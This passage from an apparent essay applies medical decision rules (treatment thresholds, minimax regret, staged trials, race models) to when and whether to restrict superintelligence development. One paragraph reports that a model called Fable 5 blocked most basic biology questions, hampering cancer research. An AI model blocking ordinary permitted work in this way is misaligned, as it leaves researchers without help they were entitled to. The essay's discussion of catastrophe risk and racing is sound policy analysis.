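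Bostrom rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He takes this as evidence that very old people still value their lives highly. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up time, which should worry a planner who assigns values to other people's years. The patients' reluctance also counts a little against the idea that the old and sick would readily gamble, although the trade they considered did not include centuries of extra life.

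Emma Pierson has more reason than most people her age to want superintelligence soon. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, 2026), she writes that she carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. One in four women with the mutation get breast cancer by 40. Pierson was 35 when she wrote the article, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Yet Pierson, a professor of AI whom Dario Amodei once mentored, hopes that the next models will disappoint.

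Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI improves fastest where it can practice endlessly, as in chess, but data about cancer come from experiments and clinical trials, which can't run at computer speed. She also thinks researchers haven't yet made full use of the AI they have. This disagreement is about the size of B, the benefit of treatment, and the formula can account for it, since a person who expects a smaller benefit should accept less risk.

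Her other reason is concern for other people. She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result, but that its effects are much broader and institutions aren't ready for them. Her example is Anthropic's release of Fable 5. The company first blocked most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Days later, the American government barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. Pierson accepted a drastic operation when the risks and benefits were her own, but she does not want to impose risks on other people for her benefit. A single essay can't show what most patients want, but it does show that a planner can't infer people's wishes from their chances of dying.

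This part of the method is fairly easy to fix. An analyst can calculate the best date separately for people of different ages, states of health and moral views, and publish the whole range instead of one average. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each group, which is a political choice and can't be settled by calculation.

### When nobody can count the cases

A doctor who estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of heart disease relies on thousands of earlier patients with similar symptoms. There is no such record for superintelligence, and the probability estimates for catastrophe that Growiec and Prettner collected range from less than 0.01% to more than 95%. The same threshold formula could therefore support anything from no restriction to a worldwide halt.

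The economist Charles Manski has studied how to choose treatments under *ambiguity*, where the decision-maker knows what could happen but has no credible probabilities. In one of his examples, a deadly new disease is spreading and only one of two possible treatments works. Nobody knows which, and no patient can have both. If everybody gets the same treatment, either everybody lives or everybody dies. If half the patients get each treatment, half will certainly survive.

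*Minimax regret* is one rule that leads to such a division. Regret is the difference between the best result a decision-maker could have had if she had known the truth and the result she gets. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Take the strong treatment from the running example, with B = 20 and H = 3, and suppose that a doctor has no idea what share of a group of patients is sick. Let d be the share she treats. If all of them are sick, her regret is 20 × (1 − d) months per patient. If all of them are healthy, it is 3 × d. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal, so

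d = B / (B + H) = 20 / 23 ≈ 87%.

A doctor who treats 87% of a group of patients, which is 100% minus the treatment threshold of 13%, limits her regret to 2.6 months per patient. It could reach 20 months if she treated nobody and 3 if she treated everybody. Dividing the group also lets her compare the treated patients with the others and adjust the share she treats in the next group.

Governments can't hedge against extinction in this way, because there is only one world. If they stopped 87% of AI developers, the remaining 13% could still cause a disaster for everyone. They could draw lots, with an 87% chance of restricting AI, but they would then be committed to one option. If they choose without drawing lots, minimax regret favors restricting AI, because its largest possible regret is 3, compared with 20 for not restricting it.

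Minimax regret has a serious weakness when people know a little about the probability. Suppose the credible estimates range from 1% to 20%. For a choice between treating everybody and treating nobody, the rule gives the same answer as the ordinary formula applied to the midpoint of the range. The midpoint is 10.5%, below the 13% threshold, so the rule favors no treatment. If one more expert estimates 40%, the midpoint rises to 20.5% and the rule favors treatment, even if a hundred others still say 5%. Somebody would have to decide whose estimates are credible, and every advocate would have a reason to exaggerate.

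Minimax regret doesn't settle which medical comparison to use either. In *restriction as treatment*, it favors restriction for anyone who thinks an unnecessary restriction would do less harm than the lack of a necessary one. In *superintelligence as operation*, the treatment is the launch. With Bostrom's life expectancies, each person would lose 1,360 years from a needless refusal to launch and 40 from a fatal launch, so the rule favors launching. People who disagree about the stakes will reach opposite conclusions with the same rule.

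A more modest fix is to find out which disagreements about probability affect the decision. When the doctor could choose between the mild and strong treatments, the mild one was best for any probability from 1.6% to 26%. If credible estimates run from 2% to 25%, everybody should choose the mild treatment, even though the highest estimate is more than 12 times the lowest. If they run from 2% to 50%, the mild and strong treatments have almost exactly the same largest regret, 2.6 months, compared with 8.5 months for no treatment. The doctor would then know that she should treat, but not how strongly. For AI, such a range could justify testing requirements without settling whether a halt is justified.

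Manski's division of patients also remains useful for harms that stay where AI is used. A school board that can't tell whether chatbots help or hurt learning can allow them in some schools and not in others. Whichever turns out to be true, only some of the students will have had the worse option.

### No second world for comparison

ProtecT measured the harm of early surgery by comparing men assigned to surgery with similar men assigned to monitoring. Researchers can't test the launch of a superintelligence this way, because there is only one world and so no comparison group.

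Earlier releases of frontier AI could count as the trial. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, and none had caused a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 10% risk, the chance of 30 releases without a catastrophe would have been only 4%, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. But it is too short to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%, and like any record of past safety, it is weak evidence about systems with new abilities.

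For some harms, staged release can replace a trial. Suppose a company has more applicants than places and admits people at random. The applicants still waiting are a control group, and researchers can compare the two groups' sleep, exam results or debts. If 3,000 people use the system and none of them suffers a particular severe harm, the true rate of that harm is probably below one in 1,000. Doctors learn about a drug's common side effects in the same way.

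Comparing early users with people on a waiting list fails when the harm spreads beyond the users. If early users flood the internet with false stories, or one of them creates a virus, the people still waiting suffer too. Researchers would then find little difference between the two groups, and might conclude that the system was harmless when it had harmed both. They could compare whole cities or countries instead, but they would have far fewer cases, and a catastrophe would cross those borders too.

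Testing before release cannot easily fill the gap either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, and lists this among the main developments since its 2025 edition. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but these plans are of limited use if the evidence they rely on is poor.

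Medicine can sometimes establish causes without randomized trials. Doctors combined disease rates, animal experiments and chemistry to show that smoking causes lung cancer. AI researchers can also combine indirect evidence, such as experiments on deliberately flawed models and reports of near misses. But doctors had many thousands of lung cancer cases to study, and AI researchers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so their indirect evidence will leave much more doubt.

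Governments could learn more about H, the harm that restrictions do, by running trials of mild restrictions, even though they can't run a trial of superintelligence. A regulator could require a 60-day wait for some kinds of AI product and not for others, choosing at random where possible. It could then measure how many sales companies lost, which useful products arrived late, and how many faults testers found during the wait. H for short delays is now largely conjecture, and these results would allow the regulator to estimate it from data. The regulator would still have to guess how much harm a ten-year halt would do.

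Companies may not stage their releases in the way that would let society learn the most. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead companies to release AI too early, especially when their systems rely on similar technology. But a company may instead hold back to learn from a rival's experiment without taking the risk itself. If enough companies do this, too few enter the market.

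### When someone else may operate

In medicine, a second opinion protects the patient because surgery usually goes ahead only if both doctors agree. When there are several AI developers, a launch can go ahead if just one of them decides to do it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls attention to this problem, the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious party determines what happens. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a launch is safe, the chance that at least one launches is about 65%.

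Bostrom gives several examples of how a pause might fail for this reason. The work could go underground or move to less scrupulous developers. If the pause exempted national security, the work could shift from civilian companies to armed forces, which would be less open and more interested in destructive uses.

Competition also changes the value of waiting. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that investment theory normally predicts delay when uncertainty is great, yet the United States and China are speeding up. The technology in the earlier example has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it isn't. A government that can wait to learn whether it is safe gets 8.5 on average, and one that proceeds now gets 4.5. If a rival went ahead in the meantime and left the waiting government with all of the danger but only half of the benefit, that government would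 get 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100, or −0.25, on average. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance that the rival goes ahead is below 46%.

For the world as a whole, a launch by an equally careful rival is worth the same 4.5 as the government's own, so waiting can only help. The government would hurry in that case to get a larger share of the benefits. But if the rival's version has a 10% chance of being dangerous, its launch is worth −1 to the world. The world would then be better off if the careful government hurried, provided the chance that the rival goes ahead is at least 42%. Anyone who claims that "we must build it before they do" therefore needs evidence that the others would go ahead and that they would be more careless.

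Economists published several models of such races in 2026. In one of them, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, companies divide their resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks.) When there are more companies, each spends a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

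This can be rational because a company that drops out still faces the risk created by the others. Suppose every company would lose 20 in a catastrophe, the winner would gain 10, and the race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe without this company. If it stays out, it loses 8 on average. If it joins, the risk rises to 45%, but it has a one-in-three chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so its average loss is only about 7.2. It therefore joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, says this may explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on development.

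In the same model, giving each company more resources, such as computing power, makes a catastrophe more likely when there are many companies but less likely when there are few, because then they spend enough of the extra on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore help in a crowded industry and do harm in a concentrated one. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that a company that can credibly commit to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too, and that a cautious public project can sometimes reduce the risk.

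Companies may also restrain themselves without a regulator. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

Suppose that developing at full speed adds 20 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth and takes 10 points from its rival's, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the disaster rate is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by half of 20 − 10, or 5 points a year, so lasting restraint is impossible if the disaster rate is below 5% a year. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up half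 of 20, or 10 points a year. If the disaster rate is above 10%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, so unrestrained racing is not stable. Between 5% and 10%, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

The middle range is encouraging because the firms only need to trust each other enough to prefer the safer outcome. Faster safety research also helps. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, holding back would sacrifice little growth, and the two limits would fall to 1% and 2%.

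The low range is more worrying. The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. A disaster rate of 4% a year would be too low to stop them from racing, even though it implies a 33% chance of disaster over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted some of society's losses.

Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm could secretly speed up and build a lead before its rival found out. In the numerical example, with a disaster rate of 6% a year and profits discounted at 15% a year, the firms can sustain restraint only if progress stays hidden for no more than about two years. With a disaster rate of 5.2%, the limit is about five months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR inside companies so that rivals learn of new capabilities sooner. Their earlier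 *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies a harsher case, in which a firm that stops can't start again.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on their opponent's previous move and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. The stakes were much lower than in a real race, but the result suggests that persuading executives that AI is dangerous may not be enough to slow them down.

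Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could achieve. He again uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which three companies at full speed take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the rule set every company's share of compute for capability research at the level best for the companies jointly, the same progress would take 69 months, with a risk of about 4%. If only one company adopted that share, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the risk would fall much less.

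The 75% is an assumption, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the companies would race as fast as the scenario requires. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of competition in his model would produce that speed. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to the real danger. The difference between one company's restraint and a common rule is more reliable. It agrees with the other models, and its cause is simple, since a company that slows down alone bears the whole commercial loss but gets only part of the safety.

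Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it could reduce the risk through better safety work but wouldn't slow the race. Even if every company in his scenario had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the risk would fall only to 54%.

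The threshold formula can account for rivals if B includes their response. Suppose a worldwide restriction has B = 20 and H = 3, as in the running example. If one country acts alone and prevents only 30% as much harm, B falls to 6. With the same H, the threshold rises from 13% to 33%. If other countries follow its example, B rises again. If the restriction just gives the lead to a more careless developer, B may be negative, and then no probability of danger would justify it. A government considering a restriction therefore has to forecast what its rivals will do as well as how dangerous AI is. It can improve that forecast by negotiating a common rule and placing inspectors where they would notice violations quickly.
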